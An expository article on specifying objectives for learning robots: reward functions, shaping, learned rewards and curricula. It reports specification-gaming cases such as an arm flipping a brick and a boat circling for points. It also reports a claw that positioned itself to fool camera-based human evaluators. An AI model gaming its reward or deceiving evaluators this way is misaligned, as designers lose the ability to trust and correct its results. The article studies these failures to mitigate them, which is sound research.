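# Telling a learning robot what to learn, do and avoid: alternatives to writing a reward function

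## How a learning robot is told what is wanted

A learning robot improves its behaviour from experience, whereas a conventional industrial robot repeats movements that engineers worked out beforehand. Repetition works well in a factory because engineers also arrange the surroundings, so that each part arrives at the same place at the same moment, and a supervisor steps in on the rare occasions when one does not. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook based on a Stanford University course, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) contrast industrial robots with self-driving cars, delivery robots and humanoids, which face combinations of tasks and constraints that nobody can list in advance.

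Nobody can program every movement of a learning robot, but a person can tell it which results are good and which are bad, and let it find the movements. People usually do this with a reward function, a formula that scores each step of the robot's behaviour. They can also use examples, logical formulas, ordinary sentences or written rules.

A greengrocer's shop might have a robot with an arm on a wheeled base, a camera and a two-fingered gripper. During opening hours it has to sort the delivered fruit into crates, one kind to a crate. At night, when nobody needs it, it may practise handling fruit to prepare for jobs the shopkeeper has not thought of yet. It must never damage anything or hurt anyone.

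### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a score by trying things out. At each moment the shop is in some state, which includes where every pear lies, how ripe it is, how full the crates are and how the arm is bent. The robot can't access the state directly. It only has an observation from its camera and joint sensors, which leaves out a pear hidden behind a melon. The robot uses the observation to choose an action, such as turning its elbow slightly or tightening its gripper. The rule that links observations to actions is called the policy, and nowadays it is usually a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside). The action changes the shop a little, and the robot receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number for that step. A learning algorithm then adjusts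 the policy so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely, and the loop repeats many times.

The algorithm maximises the total over time, which can mean giving up reward now for more of it later. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, writes this total, the return, as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the quicker route is worth slightly more. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the robot would have no reason to carry a pear across the room. The designer picks both γ and the rewards.

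A robot that always repeats the action with the best score so far never finds a better one, so the algorithm makes it try something else now and then. In the simplest scheme, the robot takes a random action on a small share of the steps. This works poorly when the reward is sparse, meaning zero for almost everything the robot could do. If the fruit robot scores 1 for a pear in the pear crate and 0 otherwise, an arm moving at random will hardly ever score, and the algorithm will have little to learn from. A designer can add smaller rewards for steps along the way, such as touching the pear or lifting it. However, each added reward creates another opportunity for specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the objective as written but not as intended.

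In the mathematics, the reward comes from the environment, but in a shop somebody has to write a program that works out from the camera picture whether the pear is in the right crate and still whole. That program is part of the reward function. One picture may not be enough to tell. Murphy mentions an agent in the video game Minecraft that has to shear a sheep for its wool. A single frame, or even a single change from one frame to the next, can leave it unclear whether the agent has done so.

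### Learning from demonstrations

A person can also show the robot what to do instead of scoring its behaviour. Someone sorts fruit by steering the arm, a computer records the sensor readings and the arm's movements, and training adjusts the policy until it produces the same actions from the same observations. This is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of learning from demonstrations, and it suits jobs that people can do but cannot easily score, such as driving a car. Its weakness is that errors compound. A slightly wrong movement brings the arm into a position that the recordings don't cover, so the next movement is worse. For example, if the demonstrator never drops a pear, the recordings don't show how to pick up a dropped one. One remedy is to let the robot run and then ask an expert for the correct action in the situations it reached. Another method infers a reward function that would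 explain the demonstrations. Infinitely many reward functions would, so the method needs further assumptions to pick one.

### What to learn, what to do, what to avoid

The shopkeeper's wishes are of three kinds: what the robot should do, what it should learn and what it should avoid. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, a proposal by Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), gives examples of each. A user may want the robot to bring about a specific result. A user may also want it to acquire all the skills it can within some class, such as handling fruit and vegetables, so that it can readily carry out tasks from that class later. A designer may want it never to hurt people or damage things, whatever its use.

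A thing to do is the easiest to specify. "Sort this morning's delivery" becomes a goal, which is a set of desired states or observations in one domain. It is a set because many arrangements are equally good, and the shopkeeper does not mind which pear lies on top. A domain consists of the robot's body and its surroundings, so replacing the gripper with a suction cup changes the domain even if the shop stays the same. In another shop, the same wish for sorted fruit may become a different goal, with bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case instead of apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

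Telling a robot what to learn is vaguer, because the tasks do not exist yet. Researchers cannot feasibly train a separate policy for every job that might come up, so they use a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as an input alongside the observation and can therefore serve many goals. The reward can simply be 1 when the robot reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Murphy also describes a graded reward, which measures how closely a camera image matches a sentence describing the goal.

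At night nobody is there to supply goals. In open-ended learning the robot sets its own and keeps acquiring skills without assigned tasks. What drives it is intrinsic motivation, an internal learning signal that needs no score from outside. Baldassarre and colleagues list three sources of such a signal:

- novelty, when an observation is unlike those in the robot's memory;
- surprise, when the robot's predictions turn out wrong;
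- competence, when the robot gets better at reaching a goal.

They also describe a way to judge the result. The robot first practises freely, and is then tested on tasks drawn at random from all those a user might set in that environment. Its average performance on these tasks measures how good the practice was.

A real shop offers far more to learn than a robot can cover in the nights available. According to *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025), the main limitation of open-ended learning robots is that they may spend their time on knowledge irrelevant to what their users want. Rewarding a robot for surprise can also lead to what researchers call the noisy TV problem. Static on a screen never becomes predictable, so a robot that earns reward for prediction errors can stay in front of it indefinitely. In a shop, the window onto the street might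 have the same effect.

Free practice is also when limits matter most. Baldassarre and colleagues imagine a curious robot that searches a personal bag, breaks a fragile object while handling it, or enters a forbidden room. The robot has no task at the time, so none of these counts as failing one. A statement of what to avoid therefore has to apply during free practice as well as assigned work, and to jobs nobody has thought of yet.

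### One score for all three

It may be possible in principle to express all of this in a single number. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of one reward signal. Murphy comments that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes", which seems right. Even if it is true, someone still has to write the formula for the fruit robot, and the three kinds of wish place conflicting requirements on it.

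A robot that must produce a result now has a different objective from one that is learning skills for later. In the formal account by Baldassarre and colleagues, the first robot needs to reach only one goal state reliably, while the second should reach every state in the goal set, or as many as possible. The first objective is therefore the robot's best competence on any goal state, and the second is its average competence over all of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten arrangements of fruit count as success. Robot A manages one of them 95 per cent of the time and each of the other nine 10 per cent of the time, while robot B manages each of the ten 70 per cent of the time. A has the higher best competence (95 per cent against 70), but B has the higher average (70 per cent against 18.5). A shopkeeper who wants the crates filled this morning should choose A, and one who wants a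 robot that can produce any of the ten arrangements later should choose B.

The designer could try to encourage practice by adding a bonus to the ordinary reward. A common bonus for visiting a state is 1/√N, where N counts the visits so far, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. If sorting a pear also earns 1, then balancing a lemon on the till for the first time earns as much as sorting a pear, and the robot can collect that bonus during the morning rush. The designer can switch the bonus off during opening hours, but with two scores and a timetable, the designer is already specifying what to do and what to learn separately.

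Damage is harder still to include in a reward. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for each piece of fruit it sorts and loses 5 for each piece it bruises (these figures are also invented). A skilled robot finds a faster movement that sorts ten more pieces a day but bruises one more. It keeps the movement because it gains 10 points and loses only 5. A beginner that sorts seven pieces out of ten and bruises three gains 7 points and loses 15. It would score higher by never moving, which earns 0, so training may well settle on that. The same penalty is too small for the skilled robot and too large for the beginner. The shopkeeper asked for a limit on damage, but a penalty lets the robot bruise more fruit as long as it sorts enough extra to make up the points.

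The discount factor makes this worse. By Murphy's calculation, a robot that acts ten times a second with γ at 0.95 has an effective horizon of about two seconds. If it leaves a crate balanced on an edge and the crate topples a minute later, the penalty barely affects its total. Raising γ to 1 counts the penalty in full but removes any incentive to hurry. In a small worked example of Murphy's, every action is then equally good, because each still allows the robot to reach the goal eventually. The sorting needs a γ below 1 and the limit needs a γ of 1, but a single total can use only one value.

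One could keep separate scores and give each a priority, so that the robot maximises a weighted sum. Baldassarre and colleagues describe an imagined case in which a user asks a robot to visit people during the day, with a priority of 10, while keeping the battery charged has a built-in priority of 2. The robot visits people and risks running flat. At night it also passes close to someone who is asleep. The user then lowers the priority of visits to 5 and adds a negative value for approaching people at night, and the behaviour improves. The improvement is assumed rather than tested, but it is realistic that the user finds better numbers by watching the robot misbehave. That method is tolerable when the mistake is a flat battery, but it is a poor way to find out how heavily to weigh an injury.

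One alternative is a strict ranking, in which the robot must satisfy safety before it attends to anything else. Nobody then has to decide how much pears count relative to people, but someone still has to define what counts as safe. Every grasp carries a small chance of a bruise, so a robot whose ranking allows no risk at all would leave the fruit where it is.

Three established lines of work each address part of the problem. Reward design defines what counts as success, curriculum learning trains a robot on tasks in a helpful order, and lifelong learning aims to keep what the robot has learned while it learns the next thing. A person still has to tell the robot which skills are worth having before anyone asks for them and which limits apply throughout. Logical formulas, plain-language instructions, written rules and "purposes" (statements of intent that hold in any domain) are more direct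 ways to do this, and the cases that follow test how well they work.

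## A reward written by hand: the robot arm that flipped the brick

Stacking one Lego brick on another is a much simpler request than any of the shopkeeper's, since anyone can see whether the bricks are stacked. Writing a reward that could teach a robot to do it still took considerable work. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack the bricks at the AI company DeepMind. Their paper, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, reports failed rewards as well as the one that worked.

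### Paying for each stage

The simulation copied a Jaco, a commercial robot arm with six joints and three fingers. Two Duplo bricks lay on a table, and the arm had to pick up the red one and stack it on the blue one. Every 50 milliseconds the policy received the joint angles and speeds, the position and orientation of both bricks, and their distances from the point where the fingertips would meet. It then set the speed of each joint and finger. An attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds.

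The obvious reward is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise, but it was too sparse for the arm to learn the task. Popov and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for earlier stages, a practice called reward shaping.

| Stage | What the program checks | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the red brick | The point between the fingertips is inside a box around the brick | 0.125 |
| Grasping it | The brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
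| Stacking it | The bricks are stacked | 1 |
| Moving towards the red brick | Distance from fingertips to brick | 0 to 0.125, more when closer |
| Carrying it to the blue brick | Distance from the held brick to its place on the blue one | 0.25 to 0.5, more when closer |

The researchers tried the terms in several combinations and trained ten networks on each. With rewards for grasping and stacking only, the arm learned to grasp, but slowly. A further reward for reaching sped this up, yet the arm still didn't stack. The arm solved the task only when the reward included all five terms. Training took fewer than 10 million steps, which 16 real arms could complete in under ten hours. The trained policies succeeded from 95.5 per cent of 1,000 random starting positions.

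The simulator gives the exact position of each brick. Popov and colleagues point out that getting this information on a real table would require extra instruments, so part of the difficulty of writing the reward would become a problem of measuring positions.

### How the arm earned rewards without stacking

Several earlier versions of the reward went wrong. In one case the arm learned a grip that earned the reaching and grasping rewards but left the brick at an angle unsuitable for stacking. In another it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose 100 steps remain. Holding the brick earns 0.25 a step, or 25 in all. Stacking it earns 1 a step for perhaps 90 steps, but only if the attempt works. An arm that succeeds once in ten tries can expect 9 from trying, so it does better by holding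 on. (The success rate is invented, and the sum ignores discounting.)

The paper mentions the best-known failure in a single clause. The program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which made the case famous, describes the reward as depending on the height of the red brick's bottom face, which normally rests on the table.

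Without its studs, each brick has height h. The red brick's bottom face is at height h above the table when the brick sits properly on the blue one, and also when it lies upside down on the table with that face pointing up. Any reward calculated from this height alone is therefore the same in both cases, and flipping a brick is much easier than stacking it.

A reader on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, asked why the arm didn't place the brick upside down on top of the blue one, which would raise the bottom face to 2h. One of the post's authors later corrected a detail in that discussion, saying that the reward was a fixed bonus for having the bottom face more than 3 centimetres up and did not grow with height. The extra height would therefore not have increased the reward.

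Popov and colleagues say of the grasping reward that the brick can only be 3 centimetres up if the arm is holding it. That is reasonable for the brick as a whole, but a single face can be that high without the arm holding the brick. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. These conditions would rule out the flip, but someone has to think of them first, and people rarely mention that a brick should be the right way up.

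The mistake can be put precisely. Call the written reward R and the intended one R*, and write J for the average total that a policy earns under either. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, say that a change from policy π to policy π′ induces reward hacking if

J_R(π′) > J_R(π) but J_R*(π′) < J_R*(π).

The new policy scores higher on the written reward and lower on the intended one. Skalse and colleagues (2022) had defined a pair of rewards as hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. The height score and the number of stacked bricks are such a pair. Suppose policy A stacks the brick in one attempt out of ten and otherwise leaves it on the table, while policy B flips it every time. B has the higher average height score, h against 0.1h, but A stacks more bricks, an average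 of 0.1 per attempt against 0.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Some shaping mistakes can be avoided mathematically. A robot that has to reach a target 3 metres away might get a bonus of 1 for every metre it moves towards the target and nothing for moving away. It can then step forward to 2 metres from the target and earn 1, step back to 3 metres and earn 0, and repeat this loop, collecting bonuses for ever without arriving. In practice, an agent that got a bonus for progress towards a goal while learning to ride a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles.

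Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the bonus and found a form that avoids them. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the state is. When the robot moves from s to the next state s′, the bonus is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. In the example, let the potential be minus the distance to the target, and let γ be 1. Moving from 3 metres to 2 earns (−2) − (−3) = 1, and moving back earns (−3) − (−2) = −1. The loop now pays 0.

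The same cancellation happens on any route. Over three moves with γ at 1, the bonuses are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂), which add up to Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). With γ below 1, the discounted bonuses after T steps add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy remains the best. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other kind of added bonus may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

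The Lego experiment gave the grasping reward on every step while the brick was up, so the reward was not potential-based. A potential-based version (with γ = 1) would add 0.25 once when the brick rose and subtract it when the brick came down. Holding the brick up would add nothing, which removes the robot's reason to keep holding it instead of stacking it.

The theorem guarantees only that the bonuses preserve the best policy under the main reward, so if the test for "stacked" is wrong, they preserve the wrong policy. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy. When stacking earned a reward of 1, flipping the brick was never the best policy, but it was easy to discover. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial estimates of each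 state's value come from the potential. Potential-based shaping therefore gives the robot a first guess about where to look, and the main reward still has to define the task.

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the main reward itself was at fault. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells how researchers used the game's own score as the reward, including its points for hitting targets along the course. The trained boat earned more by circling in a lagoon than by racing, because it could hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

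### How experts arrive at a reward

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed research on self-driving cars and asked researchers how they had chosen their rewards. Researchers described the process for eight publications, and in all eight they had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of features, trained a car on it, and changed the weights or features until the car drove acceptably. Of the ten papers the study examined most closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an attempt.

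Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how this habit affects the reward. The true measure of a task is often sparse, like the 1 for stacked bricks, so experts replace it with a denser reward and adjust that by hand. A designer who keeps adjusting the reward until one learning algorithm does well may overfit the reward to that algorithm, and another algorithm may then do badly with it on the same task. Booth and colleagues found evidence of this overfitting twice, the second time in a controlled observation study that imitated how experts usually work.

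They also found that experts tend to judge each state and action separately and score it by how good it seems. Learning algorithms maximise the total, so a sensible-looking list of scores can add up to the wrong task. The test problem in this line of research is called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent moves about a grid with food in one place and water in another, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the aim is to spend as little time hungry as possible. An expert might give 1 for a step on which the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it is only hungry, and 0 when it is thirsty. This looks fair. But an agent that stays beside the water for 100 steps collects 50 points. One that travels between food and water might spend 30 steps satisfied, 30 only hungry and 40 thirsty, for a total of 45. The agent that never eats wins. (The scores and step counts are invented.)

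One remedy is to check whole runs. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) asked 11 practitioners, all with research experience in reinforcement learning, to choose a reward that fitted a given ranking of 12 runs in a modified Hungry-Thirsty. The study tested whether a measure of agreement between a reward and the ranking helps people choose. This check seems sounder than reading down a list of scores because it compares totals, but someone must first be able to rank the runs.

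In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for a simplified driving task over four rounds. Their rewards were also hard to judge because there was no correct reward to compare them with, so the researchers counted violations of seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. These criteria described bad driving more directly than any set of weights, but the experts' rewards did not include them.

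### Tasks that no reward can express

In the cases so far, a better designer could in principle have written a better reward. But Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can capture certain tasks. Markov rewards are the standard kind, and they depend on the current state, the action and possibly the next state, but not on anything earlier.

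They considered three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each, there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward captures. Their simplest example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction. Any of the four directions will do, so there are four acceptable policies. The state consists only of the robot's square.

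If the robot may start anywhere, no Markov reward on squares can make "always north" and "always east" equally good and better than every policy that breaks the rule. If both policies earn the maximum from every starting square, then north and east are both among the best moves in every square. A robot that goes north from one square and east from the next therefore also earns the maximum, even though it has changed direction. The reward cannot prevent this because it cannot depend on the robot's previous move.

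Adding the previous direction to the state solves this case, since the reward can then be 1 for repeating that direction. But the designer has to know which part of the past matters. Abel and colleagues warn that rewards over whole histories are hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. Another option is to use logical formulas that refer to earlier moments.

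The problem also arises in randomly generated examples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every condition some of the sets had no matching reward. They also proved that a task can have a correct reward in each of several environments but no single reward that is correct in all of them, even when the states and actions are the same and only the effects of the actions differ. A designer whose robot will move between environments, or who does not know where it will work, may therefore be unable to write a single correct reward in advance.

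### What rewards do well

Abel and colleagues also show that, in any finite environment, an efficient algorithm can take a task in one of their three forms and either construct a correct reward or report that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it looks for reward values that give all of them the same total, and a higher total than any policy outside the set that differs from one of them in a single action. If no such values exist, no reward can express the task. In a small grid with a goal and a fire, a standard learning algorithm quickly found an acceptable policy using a reward built this way. However, the designer has to list the acceptable policies, which is feasible on a grid but impractical for an arm with nine moving parts.

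In practice, rewards are appealing because they are general, measurable and easy to optimise. Popov and colleagues used the same learning method for grasping a brick, stacking one already in the hand, and the whole task, and nobody had to demonstrate the movements. They tested each network after every 30 attempts and could see from the average total reward whether it was improving. An instruction such as "be careful" provides no such number until someone decides how to measure care.

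Optimisation can also find good solutions that no person would have shown the robot. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that Go players at first took for an operator's mistake, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place this move and the flipped brick on one spectrum of unexpected solutions, which differ in how well the designer specified the task. Winning at Go is unusually easy to specify because the rules define it exactly.

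The strongest evidence for plain rewards comes from the Lego experiments. Popov and colleagues went back to the reward that had failed, 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, and changed where each attempt began. A previously trained controller carried out the task for a random number of steps, and then the learning arm took over. The arm sometimes started with the brick almost in place, so it received the reward often enough to learn from it. All ten networks learned to stack within 1 million steps. The reward included no grasping bonus to exploit and specified exactly what the researchers wanted. The starting positions now supplied the knowledge that had gone into the shaping terms, and those positions had to come from a person or machine that could already do the task.

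### Specification gaming in 2026

The collection by Dharna and colleagues contains 26 accounts, 16 of them new first-hand reports, from the work of more than 100 researchers. In one, researchers were looking for varied ways for a simulated humanoid to walk, and measured how long each foot touched the ground. They had removed the rule that ends an attempt when the robot's body drops too low, and assumed that at least one foot would have to touch the ground. The humanoid fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet barely touching the ground. In another account, simulated agents playing hide-and-seek learned to ride on top of boxes, because the simulator let them apply a force to themselves even when they were off the ground.

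Dharna and colleagues conclude that designers should distrust a new objective even after extensive testing. The cases support that advice, but they don't show how common the problem is, because they were collected for being surprising. Most of the robot cases are simulated, and several are years old.

Opryshko and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They planted flaws in the rewards of three simulated robots. A reaching arm, for example, received a one-off bonus of 50 if it stayed in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. The standard algorithm learned to exploit the flaws. Their method checks a surprising experience before the robot learns from it. It trains two temporary copies of the policy, one with the experience and one without, and scores both by the robot's current estimate of what is valuable. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the robot discards the experience.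 With this check, the robots did about as well as robots trained on the true reward. The method needs some initial data in which the robot isn't exploiting a flaw, plus computing time for the extra copies. The researchers also knew which flaws were there, unlike the engineers who measured the wrong face of the brick.

A flawed reward usually works in familiar situations. While the red brick stays upright, for example, the height of its bottom face is a good guide to whether the arm has lifted it. Another 2026 method, described by Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, builds on this. It assumes only that the written reward correlates with the true one in the situations that an existing policy reaches. Elsewhere the two may differ without limit. The method trains a new policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward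 that fits this assumption. Across five test environments, it beat an earlier method in the worst case. The drawback is caution, since the method penalises the robot for straying from what the existing policy does, even when the new behaviour would be an improvement.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proposed a related idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). A designer writes a reward with certain training situations in mind and tests it there. The robot should therefore treat the formula as evidence about what the designer wants, and ask which true rewards would have led a reasonable designer to write it. By Bayes' rule,

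P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward).

The first factor on the right is high when the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training situations scores well by the true reward. Several candidates for the true reward usually meet this condition. In a new situation, the robot can choose a plan that is acceptable under all of them.

This might work for the brick as follows. Suppose the designer tested the reward only with upright bricks. The heights of the bottom and top faces then rise and fall together, so the designer could care about either. A properly stacked red brick has its bottom face at h and its top face at 2h. A flipped brick on the table has its bottom face at h and its top face at 0. The worst score for stacking is h and the worst for flipping is 0, so a cautious robot stacks the brick.

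This only works if the robot's list of possible rewards includes the height of the top face, and a person has to supply that list. The robot also needs information about which situations the designer had in mind. The calculation takes a lot of computing, because it has to consider the other rewards the designer could have written. And a robot that avoids everything its designer did not test may not pick up a new kind of fruit.

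*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses the same kind of inference to help the designer, who writes a separate reward for each environment instead of searching for one that suits them all. The method then combines these rewards into a probability distribution over the true reward.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

People can often recognise a good result without being able to define it. In a method that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, a person watches two short video clips of the robot and picks the one closer to the goal. A neural network learns a reward from these choices, and the robot learns from that reward while further comparisons come in. If the network gives the clips totals of G₁ and G₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

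1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂)).

A lead of 1 point gives a probability of about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 points about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the answers. A person would probably reject a flipped brick at once, even if they had never thought of a rule against it.

However, this makes the reward depend on what people can see. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment from the same project in which a simulated claw had to grasp an object while evaluators watched from a single camera. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object, and people preferred those clips. As with the brick, someone had to notice the trick before it could be corrected, which the researchers did by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

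Comparisons also take up people's time, and they cover only the behaviour people have watched. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy with large regret, meaning one that falls far short of the best policy by the true reward. The main cause is that the robot's behaviour changes as it learns. If people have compared only clips of an arm that lifts bricks clumsily but keeps them upright, the learned reward for a flip is a guess. If the guess is too high, training steers the arm towards flipping, and people have to compare new clips to correct the reward.

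## A curriculum: the robot hand that learned to turn a Rubik's Cube

The Lego arm learned from its simplest reward once the researchers changed where its attempts began. Curriculum learning also changes what a robot practises, by ordering its training tasks so that earlier ones prepare it for later ones.

The AI company OpenAI used a curriculum to train a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues report in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) that the policy learned entirely in simulation and then controlled a real hand.

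A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, computed the sequence of turns that would solve the puzzle, and the policy learned only to carry them out without dropping the cube. Each goal was a single movement, either a rotation, which turns the top face by 90 degrees, or a flip, which turns the whole cube so that a different face is on top.

The reward was written by hand. The policy earned points for bringing the cube closer to the current goal and lost them for moving it away. It earned another 5 points for reaching a goal and lost 20 for dropping the cube.

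### Widening the simulation step by step

A simulated cube never behaves exactly like a real one. Engineers therefore vary the friction, weights and other properties of the simulation at random during training, so that the policy can't depend on any exact value. This is domain randomisation. In an earlier project OpenAI's researchers had chosen the range of each property themselves, which took months of tuning. Automatic domain randomisation starts with almost no variation and adds more as the policy improves:

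1. Each property, or parameter, starts at a single value that matches the real robot as well as the engineers can manage.
2. In about half of the simulated runs, the program picks one parameter and sets it to the top or bottom end of its current range. It draws the other parameters at random from their own ranges.
3. It counts how many goals the policy reaches before it drops the cube, runs out of time or gets to 50.
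4. After 240 such tests at the same end of the same range, it averages the counts. If the average is 20 or more, it moves that end outwards by 0.02. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the end inwards by 0.02. Otherwise the end stays where it is.

The program then clears those results and collects new ones. In the other half of the runs, it draws every parameter from its range and uses the run only for training.

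For example, the simulator calculates the width of the cube as 57 mm × e^(0.15s), where s is the setting that the program adjusts. At the start s is 0, so every cube is 57 mm wide. The table shows how the upper end of the range changes over three updates, using invented test averages.

| Update | Width tested | Average goals in 240 tests | Change in s | New upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.00 mm | 24 | 0 to 0.02 | 57.17 mm |
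| 2 | 57.17 mm | 21 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 57.34 mm |
| 3 | 57.34 mm | 9 | 0.04 to 0.02 | 57.17 mm |

By the end of training, the cubes ranged from 49 to 66 mm. Reaching those sizes took about 50 steps in each direction, so the program needed at least 12,000 tests at each end for this one parameter. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with the true value of 9.8.

The best policy trained for several months and gathered roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. In that time the researchers also improved the simulator, changed the neural network and adjusted the randomisation algorithm, so the policy's improvement did not come from the curriculum alone.

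### Results on the real hand

Akkaya and colleagues tested each policy ten times on the same sequence of moves. They started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. The full sequence had 43 goals, 26 rotations and 17 flips. Half the sequence was 22 goals, including 15 rotations.

| Training | How the system sensed the faces | Average goals reached | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
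|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20 per cent success rate comes from only ten trials, two of which succeeded. A third stopped at 42 goals, one short of full success. The test was unusually hard, since almost every scrambled cube needs fewer than 26 quarter turns. But both full successes relied on a modified cube with electronics inside that reported how far each face had turned.

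The large difference in the table is between two weeks of training and several months at a larger scale. Only the first two rows compare hand-set and automatic ranges fairly, and neither of those policies got halfway. The evidence is clearer on a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a plain block to a series of orientations. The policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successes in a row, against 2.7 for hand-set ranges after the same training time. An older policy with hand-set ranges had once averaged 18.8 on this task, but managed only 4.0 when the researchers ran it again, presumably because the hand and the simulation had changed.

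These comparisons show that wide ranges help, but not that widening them gradually matters, since a policy might do just as well if it trained on the widest ranges from the start. Akkaya and colleagues checked this in simulation with the block task. They trained four new policies from scratch, each on a fixed set of ranges that the automatic method had reached at a different point in its training. The policy trained on gradually widening ranges became good much faster than all four, and among those four, the ones with wider ranges took longer to train. The researchers suspect that a hard enough task with wide enough ranges would be impossible to learn from scratch, but they did not test this.

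The variety seems to have taught the policy to adjust to whichever cube it was holding. In simulation, its first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones. Its network has a memory, and the researchers could tell from the contents, with more than 80 per cent accuracy, whether a simulated cube was larger or smaller than average.

### What counts as a curriculum

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave a mathematical definition for machine learning in general. Let P(z) be the distribution of examples z that the learner should eventually master, and let λ run from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. Each example has a weight W_λ(z) between 0 and 1, and at stage λ the learner draws its examples from

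Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) P(z).

At the end, every weight is 1, so the learner trains on P itself. The sequence is a curriculum if no weight ever falls and the entropy of Q_λ, which measures how varied the examples are, keeps rising. Suppose the fruit robot should end up handling apples, pears and figs equally often. It could start with apples, then add pears, then figs, and the entropy would rise from 0 to 1 to 1.58 bits.

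The definition doesn't include a measure of easiness, so Bengio and colleagues chose one for each experiment. In one, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles. It made the fewest mistakes when it spent the first half of its training time on these simpler shapes. A network that trained on both sets mixed together did worse, so the gain didn't come from the extra examples alone.

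The training of the robot hand doesn't quite fit this definition, because a range can narrow again and the weight of some cubes then drops back to 0. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives a broader definition, in which a curriculum is a graph. Each node holds experience from one or more tasks, and an arrow from one node to another means that the robot trains on the first before the second. All paths lead to a final task. The same task may appear at several nodes, so the robot can come back to it. Each task consists of states, actions, the effects of those actions, and a reward function, so a curriculum of this kind still needs a reward for each task.

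### Who sets the order

In most of the applications Narvekar and colleagues surveyed, people designed the curriculum. A designer can fix the whole sequence before training starts. *Guided Curriculum Learning for Walking Over Complex Terrain* (2020) did this for a two-legged robot, and removing any component of the curriculum made the robot perform worse or stopped it from learning.
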